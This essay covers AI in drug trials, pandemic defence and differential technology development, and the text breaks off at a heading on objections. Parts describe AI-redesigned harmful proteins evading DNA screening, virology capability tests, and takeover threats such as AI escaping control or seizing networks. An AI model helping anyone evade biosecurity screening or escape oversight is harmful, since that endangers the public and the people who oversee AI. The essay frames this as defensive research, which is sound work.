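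A review of cancer research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, discusses an analysis of a small sample of drugs from companies built around AI. Between 80% and 90% of them passed phase 1, well above the historical average, but only about 40% passed phase 2, which is normal. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found the same pattern among small drug companies. 75% of their AI-enabled programmes passed phase 1, substantially more than similar programmes without AI, but they did no better in phase 2.

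This is probably because the two phases test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, for example whether it is safe and stays in the blood long enough, and AI has become good at designing molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on how well researchers understand the disease. Most programmes in Roland's analysis used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target.

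A simple calculation shows what this pattern is worth. Suppose that 50% of drugs pass phase 1, 40% of those pass phase 2, and 60% of those pass phase 3 and win approval. Then:

share of drugs approved = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12%

The three rates are invented, but the total matches the industry's approval rate of about 12% in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 80% and changed nothing else, the total would rise to about 19%. That would be a large gain for companies with few candidates. But they would still need about four phase 2 trials for every approved drug, because 1/(0.4 × 0.6) is about 4.2. To reduce the number of large, slow trials that fail, AI would have to get better at choosing targets.

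### Why data and trials hold back progress

AI has recently proved major results in mathematics, but biology, unlike mathematics, requires new observations of the world. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of moving a gene from a small plant called *Arabidopsis* into a common bacterium. Biologists generally can't predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein from the gene, so they have to try it. An AI trained on what biologists have already published has the same gaps in its knowledge, however well it reasons.

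In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced more than $125 million in grants to fill some of these gaps. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that some very useful datasets never get made because no single company or university gains enough from paying for them. The example they want to follow is AlphaFold2, the AI that predicts protein shapes. DeepMind built it using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, and showed that it worked in an open competition. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, researchers had needed about 50 years to work out the shapes of half of all human proteins by hand, and in July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every one. But researchers had to do much of that slow work before anyone could train an AI to replace it.

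The OpenAI Foundation's grants include three quite different projects:

- **OpenADMET** will measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, then hold competitions for AI models that predict it.
- **CTD Commons** will try to obtain and publish the files of failed drugs, including animal tests and letters to and from the FDA. Scientific papers contain only a small fraction of this material.
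- **The University of North Carolina** will study hundreds of tumours to improve personalised cancer vaccines. Designers of these vaccines now have to predict from a tumour's genes which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The university will measure the targets directly, along with how strongly patients' immune systems react to them.

Mahajan and Trefethen write that 90% of drug candidates fail in trials, often because it is hard to predict how the body will absorb them. But the pass rates show that AI-designed drugs already do well in phase 1, where many absorption problems should show up, which casts some doubt on that emphasis. They fail later, because they don't help patients. Better absorption data could still prevent some of those failures, since a drug can't work if too little of it reaches the target. But CTD Commons and the tumour measurements may help more at the step where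 AI has helped least.

More data would not remove the need for trials, and the part of the work that AI has sped up was never the limiting step. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug has to last long enough for untreated patients to get noticeably worse, and no computer can speed up that decline. Roland reports that total development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, because trials took longer, partly because of slow recruitment, and companies waited longer between them.

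Some companies hope to replace part of this testing with simulations. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, uses DNA data to model patients who would qualify for a trial, then simulates the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several important trials before the results were known. KSL reports that five of the first six were correct, including the failure of a muscular dystrophy drug that its maker, Novartis, had expected to earn $5 billion a year. The incorrect prediction was that another Novartis drug would succeed.

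Predictions published in advance are much better evidence than explanations given afterwards. But tossing a coin for each of six trials would get at least five right about 11% of the time, so BioinvestGPT needs a longer record. If its predictions keep coming true, companies could avoid many trials that would fail. The drugs it predicts will work would still need testing in people.

### How does Amodei's forecast stand?

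Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The benefits would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases and eliminating most cancers. The forecast was conditional on a "powerful AI" smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, which did not exist when he wrote.

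Amodei anticipated the objection that data and trials would slow everything down. He argued that a superhuman AI could help produce the data biology lacks, because it would design experiments and direct the people who carry them out, as well as analyse existing results. He rejected both the view that such an AI would transform the world almost at once and the view that it would add very little. He expected the truth to lie somewhere in between and to vary by field.

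His forecast amounts to about ten years of progress every year. In July 2026, Amodei told the medical news site STAT that AI had not yet reached that rate, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He blamed the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it, and the infrastructure around science. He is still optimistic. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reports that in November he expected cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to be "relics of the past" in less than a decade.

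Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, calls such timelines "complete BS". Vertex tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds, and Leiden says none of them produced a working drug on its own. That is a fair criticism of those tools, but Amodei's forecast is about much more capable systems.

The length of trials is a more serious problem for Amodei's prediction. NDTV puts the usual time to develop a drug at 10 to 12 years. At that pace, a drug started in November 2026 would reach patients between late 2036 and late 2038, after Amodei's decade had ended. For him to be right about all four groups of diseases, most of the cures would have to come from drugs already in development, or trials would have to become much shorter. He might still be right about how fast scientists make discoveries but wrong about when patients benefit.

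### The enzyme that two teams found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery of its own. Its biologists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

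Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team had not published its work, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used those findings to train later models. Anthropic answered that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team could not see those transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

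Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains. Anthropic says Claude's contribution was to recognise that the repeating pattern beside the enzyme was part of a larger system. Mestre says his team had found this more than a year earlier. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic has not published its exact prompts, so outsiders can't check this. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

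No public evidence shows that Claude learned of the system from Mestre's files. Two groups often make the same discovery independently, and if that happened here, the 21-hour search was impressive. But the search made little difference either way, because the Copenhagen team already knew about the system and would presumably have published it. The main gain was that other scientists heard about it sooner.

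Nobody knows yet what the system does. It might lead to a new way of editing genes, or it might have no medical use. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Anthropic's biologists now have to do that work in a laboratory.

### What can AI add to pandemic defence?

The need for laboratory work limits people who want to cause harm as well as those who want to cure disease. One place to stop would-be attackers is the purchase of synthetic DNA, which scientists routinely order from companies that build it to a specified sequence. Many of these companies first check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and ask more questions if they find a match.

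AI has made that comparison less reliable. Protein design tools can rewrite a harmful protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein might still work. In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether screening software would detect such proteins. They used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, and the screening programs missed many of them. After the researchers worked with the software's makers to update it, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

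The researchers ran the whole test on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. The repair was quick because they told the people who could fix the problem before they told the public, much as security researchers do with software flaws. AI that predicts what a sequence would do, instead of checking what it resembles, can improve screening further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists one such project, at the California Institute of Technology.

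The remaining 3% is a good reason for companies to check who their customers are as well. Screening achieves little if a customer can go to a company that doesn't do it. Coefficient Giving's 2026 *Request for Proposals* on biosecurity therefore offers money to people who would campaign for enforceable screening laws in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere.

If someone releases a pathogen anyway, early warning becomes very valuable. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes 12 days earlier arrives four doublings sooner, when there are one-sixteenth as many infections. AI could help by sorting through genetic sequences from hospitals and sewage and flagging any that look new.

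To do this, an AI must first retrieve the right data. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to collect virus sequences from a public database that virologists use to track diseases and design diagnostic tests. Even the best models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% with a tool designed for AI agents. The test shows that a modest improvement to a database can matter as much as a better model, but it covered only one preparatory task, so it doesn't show that AI would detect an outbreak sooner than people do.

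AI can also help design treatments. In September 2026 China conditionally approved Mprosevir, a drug for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. Its developers, at Westlake University and related organisations, started with a library of 49 billion compounds. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that a chemical screening method reduced these to just over 100 candidates, and an AI model then narrowed them to nine in a few days. Six of the nine showed strong activity in tests.

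Mprosevir took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of its clinical trials. That is very fast for a new drug but far too slow to stop a pandemic in its first year. Vaccines can be faster, but testing them takes much longer than designing them. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, then needed most of the year to test it. A better design tool could have saved only a few days. AI could help more if it produced vaccines that worked against whole families of viruses, because companies could test them before an outbreak.

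### Could AI help someone cause an outbreak?

An AI that knows enough biology to help a vaccine designer may also help someone who wants to do harm. The strongest evidence for this comes from tests of what models know. In April 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored about 44%, and models have improved a great deal since then.

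Answering questions about biology is easier than doing laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biological tasks. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

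These two results are consistent if most beginners are held back more by a lack of hands-on skill than by a lack of knowledge. That is reassuring about amateurs using the models of mid-2025, but much less so about trained biologists, who already have the skill and might lack only a particular piece of knowledge, or about later models that can guide someone through a mistake as it happens. Coefficient Giving wants to fund tests of whether AI can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens, and wants to know how quickly freely downloadable models are catching up in this area.

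The problem is harder in medical research because open data help everyone who can download them, including people who would misuse them. Coefficient Giving asks for studies of whether a lack of particular biological datasets limits dangerous AI capabilities, or whether better models would develop those capabilities without the data. The answer matters to anyone who funds public data. Measurements of how the body absorbs ordinary drugs, like those OpenADMET will publish, seem unlikely to help anyone build a pathogen, but data on what makes a virus spread more easily could.

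### Defences that work against any pathogen

Most medical defences work only against diseases that somebody has already identified. A flu vaccine does nothing against a new coronavirus, and someone who designs a pathogen could try to make it resistant to existing vaccines and drugs. Clean indoor air is much harder to get around. A filter removes particles from the air whatever virus or bacterium they carry, so it works before anyone knows there is an outbreak.

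The arithmetic of epidemics shows why partial protection can be enough. An outbreak grows while each infected person infects more than one other, and shrinks when the number falls below one. Suppose that each person would normally infect three others, all through the air. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections, and masks prevent half of the rest, then:

new infections per person = 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

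The outbreak dies out, although neither measure would have stopped it alone. These numbers are invented, and a more contagious disease would need stronger measures. But health authorities could stop an outbreak this way without knowing what the pathogen was or waiting for a vaccine.

Coefficient Giving puts clean air and protective equipment among its main priorities, and says it is much less likely to fund early detection or medicines that work against any pathogen. It wants to reduce the number of pathogens people breathe in by "orders of magnitude", meaning at least a hundredfold. Its ideas are mostly cheap and simple, such as air purifiers that use household fabric when proper filters run out, and stocks of reusable masks for the workers who keep power and water running. It also worries about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.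 Human immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could persist in the environment, so people might need long-term protection.

Clean air has limits too. It does little against diseases that spread through water, food or insects, and purifiers help only once they are installed. The evidence for some of these methods is incomplete, and Coefficient Giving is still asking researchers to measure how well they work in real rooms. AI has only a small part to play, because most of the work is making filters and masks and persuading building owners and governments to buy them.

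### Which of this work affects the risk of extinction?

A cure for Alzheimer's could be one of AI's greatest benefits. Millions of people would keep their memories, and their families would not have to watch them decline. A cure would have almost no effect on the risk of extinction, but the OpenAI Foundation's Alzheimer's programme doesn't need to reduce that risk to be worth funding.

The AI used to find the cure might affect that risk, depending on what else it can do. A model that only predicts how patients' memories will change is no use to a terrorist, but a general model that can plan any biological experiment might help one. The general model's developer therefore has to limit misuse, even if every drug the model finds is good.

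Pandemic defence can protect people from ordinary illness, and it might also prevent a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from. The second benefit depends on the design. Mprosevir helps people with COVID-19 but would probably do nothing against an engineered bacterium. DNA screening could stop an attack, though it won't prevent anyone from catching flu. Clean air can provide both benefits. A school that installs good filters should have fewer children at home with colds this winter, and the filters would already be running if a far more dangerous disease arrived.

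## Can beneficial uses lower existential risk?

The case that beneficial uses of AI can lower existential risk is largely about timing. People may be unable to stop others from inventing a dangerous technology, but they may be able to get protection ready first, such as air filters that are already running when a dangerous pathogen appears.

### Getting the protection ready first

Nick Bostrom called this approach "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought governments would probably fail to stop any technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a few cheats do limited damage, but he worried that a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that could copy themselves in the wild might end humanity. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast each technology develops,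 and so over which arrives first. Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues argue in *Differential technology development* (2022) that low-emission energy shows people can deliberately change when technologies arrive. In a chapter with the same title, their co-author Anders Sandberg reports that the price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. Ten doublings therefore cut the price by almost 90%, so early buyers of expensive panels helped cheap ones arrive sooner.

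Some technologies, such as solar power, protect people by replacing a more harmful technology. Others, such as seat belts, leave the dangerous technology as it is and limit the damage it does. A third kind changes the dangerous technology itself, as the United States did when it began adding coded locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s to make misuse harder. Inventing a protection early achieves little if the people who need it won't use it. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the coded locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.

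Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is probably the clearest current example. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all of today's encryption. Cryptographers already know what the new encryption has to withstand and can install it before such computers exist.

The approach is much harder to apply to AI. Sandberg thinks it works poorly for general-purpose technologies because nobody can foresee all their effects. Even specialists can misjudge much narrower inventions. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, so he published it, and American engineers used it to build a stealth bomber. The approach is therefore safer to apply to particular uses of AI, such as screening DNA orders, than to AI as a whole.

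### Defensive acceleration and short timelines

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a related idea to a wider audience in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. Like Bostrom, he wants defence to advance faster than attack, but he also wants to avoid defences that give more power to a central authority, because that authority may itself become dangerous.

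His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most people do nothing at first, because filters already clean their indoor air. Pocket air testers get a software update within a day of scientists sequencing the virus's genome. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out in two months without a lockdown order.

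Buterin also matches a defence to each way an AI might take over the world. He says people need better cyber defence against hacking, clean air and vaccines against a plague, and what he calls "info-defence" against attempts to persuade them to trust the AI or distrust one another. One example of info-defence is the Community Notes that users add to misleading posts on X.

AI safety researchers replied that Buterin's plan might work if superintelligence were fifty years away. They argued that if AGI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his first essay and accepted that he had proposed no specific way to slow the technology down.

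His first remedy is to hold an AI's users and makers legally liable for catastrophic harm it does, along with the owners of any equipment it hijacks to do it. A laboratory that might have to pay for a plague made on its machines would have a strong reason to secure them.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three major international bodies all sign a new authorisation every week. He regards both measures as temporary, because he expects laptops to be able to do what supercomputers did about five years earlier. They are meant to give people time to build defences.

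*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic analysis, supports this combination of slowing down and building defences. It shows how to account for two reasons to expand a risky technology slowly: people have time to learn whether it is harmful, and time to make it less so. It also allows for harms getting harder to reduce as the technology spreads, which would make early defences more valuable.

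Getting anyone to agree to a pause is difficult. Buterin thinks that militaries are the most likely creators of a catastrophic superintelligence, and that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. His chips would stop for everyone at once, which would make exemptions harder. But rival governments would first have to agree to install them, and he observes that the world is becoming less cooperative.

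### Forethought's plan for AI tools

Buterin's defences include every kind of technology, from air filters to cryptography. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), a paper for Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt focus on uses of AI that could prevent an existential catastrophe. They identify three groups of tools that they think people should develop faster.

**Tools for foresight**, such as AI forecasters, fact-checkers and assistants for moral philosophy, would help people notice dangers and think clearly about them. If a forecaster had a long record of being right, two rival governments might both believe its warning about a new weapon. But a forecast reduces risk only if somebody with power acts on it, and leaders often ignore accurate warnings.

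**Tools for coordination** would help when everyone would prefer an agreement but nobody can reach or enforce one. For example, two AI companies might both want to slow down, but each fears that the other would cheat. An AI could compare thousands of possible deals using private information that neither company wants to show the other. Another AI could then check that both companies keep the agreement, without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

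Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could also do serious harm. A small group could use them to take power and keep it. A tool that makes promises binding can make threats binding too, which could start a race to extort others. Humanity might also commit itself permanently to a bad choice before it knew enough to choose well.

**Tools for specific risks** include automated alignment research, better protection for AI models' files and monitoring for new pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that automation could turn alignment from a problem people can't solve in time into one they can solve with enough computing power. That depends on automating alignment research before the research that makes AI more capable, but DeepMind expects both to speed up at about the same rate.

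They accept that other applications might help indirectly, for instance if better harvests prevented a war. But they guess that the most valuable tools are in these three groups, where the tools affect the risk more directly.

#### How to speed them up

Companies will build many useful AI tools without any help. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. Extra effort might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by only weeks or months, but they think it could gain many months, or even years, for tools that companies neglect. An AI treaty inspector is plausibly one of these, since it would have very few customers.

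They suggest four kinds of work:

- **Data and tests.** Researchers could collect examples of bad decisions to train an assistant that catches such mistakes, or write a test that measures how well an AI negotiates.
- **Improvements to finished models.** Engineers can build software around an existing model that helps it do a particular task. The next model may make this software obsolete, but it could still help at a critical time.
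- **Computing power.** As AI does more research, the people who decide how to use the chips will increasingly decide which fields advance. Advocates could persuade companies and governments to reserve some for safety.
- **Barriers outside AI.** A tool may need a better interface, stronger privacy or an institution that is ready to use it.

In cyber defence, removing barriers outside AI would probably help most, because people already install patches much more slowly than AI finds flaws.

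Some tools on Forethought's list will also be harder to improve than others, because their output is harder to check. Software flaws are easy to confirm, but moral philosophy has no agreed answers to check against, and a long-range forecast may take years to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. If that gap lasts, tools for foresight may arrive after the dangers they are meant to reveal.

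Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought in March 2025 that "perhaps around 30%" of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools. They expected the right share could later exceed half. Their reasons were that AI will do more and more of the world's important work, that few people are trying to direct it towards safety, and that many small teams can work on tools without competing for the attention of the same few politicians.

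These are good reasons for more people to do this work, but they don't show that the figure should be 30% rather than 10% or 50%. It is a judgement that isn't based on a calculation. The downside of reaching it also depends on what people would stop doing. A programmer who leaves an advertising company to build a forecasting tool gives up nothing that matters for safety, but an experienced alignment researcher who leaves research to build one may give up a great deal.

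#### Does this speed up AI in general?

Improving AI's ability to do safety research might also improve its ability to build more powerful AI. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt treat this concern differently depending on the tool. A negotiation tool, for example, is far from the core of AI research. It might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from building stronger models. They expect the net effect to be very small.

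Automated research is different because methods developed for one field can spread to another. Even a test can have this effect, since training a model to do well on it may improve the model's other abilities too. The proposal for such cases is to compare the benefit of having the tool earlier with the benefit of having more time before powerful AI arrives. This comparison may not always favor the tool.

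They still prefer speeding up protection to slowing down danger, because it provokes less opposition and needs no one's permission. Sandberg similarly points out that if a hundred funders consider a protective project and only one sees its value, that one can still pay for it. But a dangerous project also needs only one backer who misjudges it. Being able to act alone makes protection easier to start, but it doesn't ensure that protection arrives before the danger.

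### How much is a head start worth?

A simple model can show when these tools reduce risk. Suppose a dangerous AI ability arrives w months before the protection against it, and that each unprotected month carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Once the protection arrives, the risk disappears. Then:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−0.02w)

The economist Li Gan uses the same kind of formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan calculates that a 1% chance of catastrophe each month gives a chance of about 11% over a year, slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe can happen only once. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

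| What the work achieves | Unprotected months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 21% |
| Protection comes 6 months sooner | 6 | 11% |
| Protection comes 6 months sooner, danger 3 months sooner | 9 | 16% |
| Protection comes 6 months sooner, danger 6 months sooner | 12 | 21% |
| Protection comes 6 months sooner, danger 8 months sooner | 14 | 24% |

The work leaves the risk unchanged when it brings the danger and the protection forward by the same number of months. It can therefore be worth doing even if it speeds up dangerous AI somewhat. In the third row, this speedup cancels about half the benefit, but the risk is still five percentage points lower than without the work.

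That rule is too generous when the side effect affects other dangers. Suppose an engineered plague and loss of control each carry a 2% monthly chance of catastrophe for the 12 months before protection arrives. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 38%. A tool that brings plague protection six months sooner cuts this to 30%, but the risk from loss of control stays at 22%.

Suppose that building the tool also speeds up AI in general, so that both dangers arrive three months sooner. The unprotected period for the plague falls from 12 months to nine, but the period for loss of control grows from 12 to 15. That brings the total back to 24 months and the combined risk back to 38%. If there were a third equally dangerous path, the tool would increase the overall risk. With n such paths, the tool lowers the combined risk only if it brings the protection forward by more than n times as many months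 as it does the dangers. Faster AI might also make the other protections arrive earlier, which would make this condition easier to meet.

This is a strong reason to prefer tools that do little to speed up general AI progress. Better air filters don't bring dangerous AI closer, so getting them even somewhat sooner is a benefit with no offsetting AI risk. An automated researcher could bring dangerous AI closer, so it has to bring protection forward by much more to be worth the risk.

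The model also tests Forethought's claim that a small speed-up can matter greatly if it makes protection arrive before danger instead of after it. If risk builds up month by month, changing the order has no special importance. Protection that arrives on time instead of one month late removes about two percentage points of risk, not much more than protection that arrives 11 months late instead of 12.

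But some risks come from a single step. Suppose that switching on a new AI without protection carries a 20% chance of catastrophe at that moment and none afterwards. Protection removes the whole risk if it is ready the day before, and none of it if it arrives a day late. The claim is therefore most convincing for sudden dangers, such as the first release of an AI that could escape human control. Criminals' use of AI is usually a more gradual danger, because each attack is a separate event and late protection still prevents later attacks.

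Protection rarely arrives all at once either. Gan models safety research as knowledge that gradually lowers the risk. In his main scenario, which uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a company has to halve the risk almost six times to reach an acceptable level. Even if it spent all its computing power on safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk. Funders therefore can't know in advance whether their money will bring protection forward by six months or six days.

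A gap between danger and protection is also less alarming if older safeguards already cover the new ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing safeguards can be adequate even when AI changes faster than society responds, for instance because a developer can delay a release until new controls are ready. In the model, such a delay would postpone the danger, which is just as useful as getting the protection sooner.

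### Preparing society for dangerous AI

Other writers doubt that anyone can keep dangerous AI abilities scarce for long, and want to prepare society to withstand them. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organisation that will work on this resilience and on how institutions adapt to AI. They consider AI transformative and want many kinds of defence against its risks, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected kind and want it to become central. Zaremba makes a similar case for the OpenAI Foundation.

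Kapoor and Narayanan gave a fuller argument earlier in 2026, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. AI has no comparable ingredient. Its main methods are widely known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that relies on restricting access therefore has a single barrier, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could destroy it.

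Resilience puts many barriers in an attacker's way. Someone who wants to start a plague needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can make each of these harder to get, no matter which AI the attacker uses, if any.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is software testing. Automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have long found far more flaws than any person could. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders made them a routine part of building software. This precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer only finds a flaw, whereas the OpenAI models in Britain's Zero Energy test went on to take control of a network. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier changes were painful. When computer worms were new, teenagers could knock major websites offline.

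*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* groups such measures by when they act. It gives the example of an AI that writes convincing scam emails to particular people. Enforcing fraud laws would discourage some criminals from sending them. Spam filters and public warnings would stop many of the emails from working. Insurance could repay some of the victims afterwards. The paper compares this with road safety, where deaths began to fall around 1970 because of measures such as seat belts, airbags and speed limits, although the number of vehicles kept growing.

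However, road safety, like fire safety, improved only after many deaths, and nobody can compensate victims after extinction. Protection against existential risks would have to come entirely from measures that prevent an attack or stop it from succeeding.

Governments may have reasons to pay for resilience even if they think extinction is unlikely. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND presents resilience as part of national competition, arguing that AI's value depends on how much benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Officials could look for their country's weakest points with the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a method for assessing how vulnerable and resilient a society is to advanced AI. Testing a model before its release is not a good way to find these weaknesses, because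 the harm also depends on who uses the model and what they can reach with it.

The main weakness of this approach is that it may be too slow. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will affect jobs slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. They also recognise that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. But schools, hospitals and power companies have to change how they work in order to defend themselves. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that institutions adapt slowly, resilience will develop slowly too, and their theory is a reason to worry about misuse.

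They partly concede this. They think the US government has neglected resilience because it requires many agencies to pass laws, find money and share information, which the government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier. They would rather fix the government than accept the restrictions, but that is a very large project to finish before the next dangerous model arrives.

AI might also improve faster than society can adopt it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that it will take less than four years to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge work to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 25% chance that it will take less than one. The post therefore predicts that superhuman AI will arrive before society has finished adopting human-level AI. Defences designed for human-level AI might then be out of date by the time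 hospitals and power companies install them.

These are personal estimates, and resilience would have a much better chance if progress were slower. Still, the possibility of fast progress is a reason to favour defences whose effectiveness doesn't depend on what the attacker's AI can do, such as clean indoor air, over defences such as spam filters.

### Could advanced AI lower other existential risks?

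AI could also protect humanity from dangers that AI did not create. Bostrom made this argument in 2002, in the same paper that introduced differential technological development. He thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it "would help diminish other risks". For example, if someone invented destructive self-copying machines, humanity would be vulnerable until it had a defence. A superintelligence could design that defence much faster, which would shorten the dangerous period (w in the timing model).

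Bostrom also gave a reason to develop superintelligence before such machines. A superintelligence could help control the machines, but having the machines first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He thought humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so it might as well have that help with the other dangers.

Some economists think that economic growth could also lower existential risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses models of growth in which people can invent either ordinary technology or safety technology. A society might spend far more on safety once it is richer. If every year until then carries some risk of self-destruction, faster growth could reduce the total risk by getting society to that point sooner. An AI that cured diseases and raised incomes could then help humanity survive even if nobody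 designed it to. But the models also suggest that safety research deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal, because both compete for the same inventors.

A serious problem with the argument for superintelligence is that creating it may be more dangerous than waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes the risk of remaining in a dangerous situation, which grows every year, from the risk of taking a dangerous step. Creating advanced AI is probably the most dangerous step. Delaying it by a year would prolong exposure to other threats but also allow another year of alignment research.

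Suppose all other existential risks total 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would end them. Getting it ten years sooner would avoid about one percentage point of risk. If rushing raised the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 12%, it would add more risk than it avoided. These numbers are invented, and much higher risks from other sources would reverse the result. But the 2022 paper doesn't recommend waiting for centuries, because alignment research would probably yield less each year and someone might invent another dangerous technology in the meantime.

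The benefit also depends on solving alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence would add to the dangers it was supposed to remove. Even an aligned one might not be able to handle every risk. Sandberg observes that people are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet are often surprised by their own inventions.

Much of the protection against other risks doesn't require superintelligence, which people might be unable to control. A government that fears an engineered plague, for example, can pay for better DNA screening and cleaner indoor air now.

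## Do beneficial uses distract from existential risk or add to it?

Critics of beneficial uses raise four objections: money spent on things like air filters can't also pay for alignment research, resilience is useless against a misaligned superintelligence, useful AI brings dangerous AI closer, and companies can market ordinary products as safety work. Some critics of existential-safety work make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

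### Is resilience worthless against a superintelligence?

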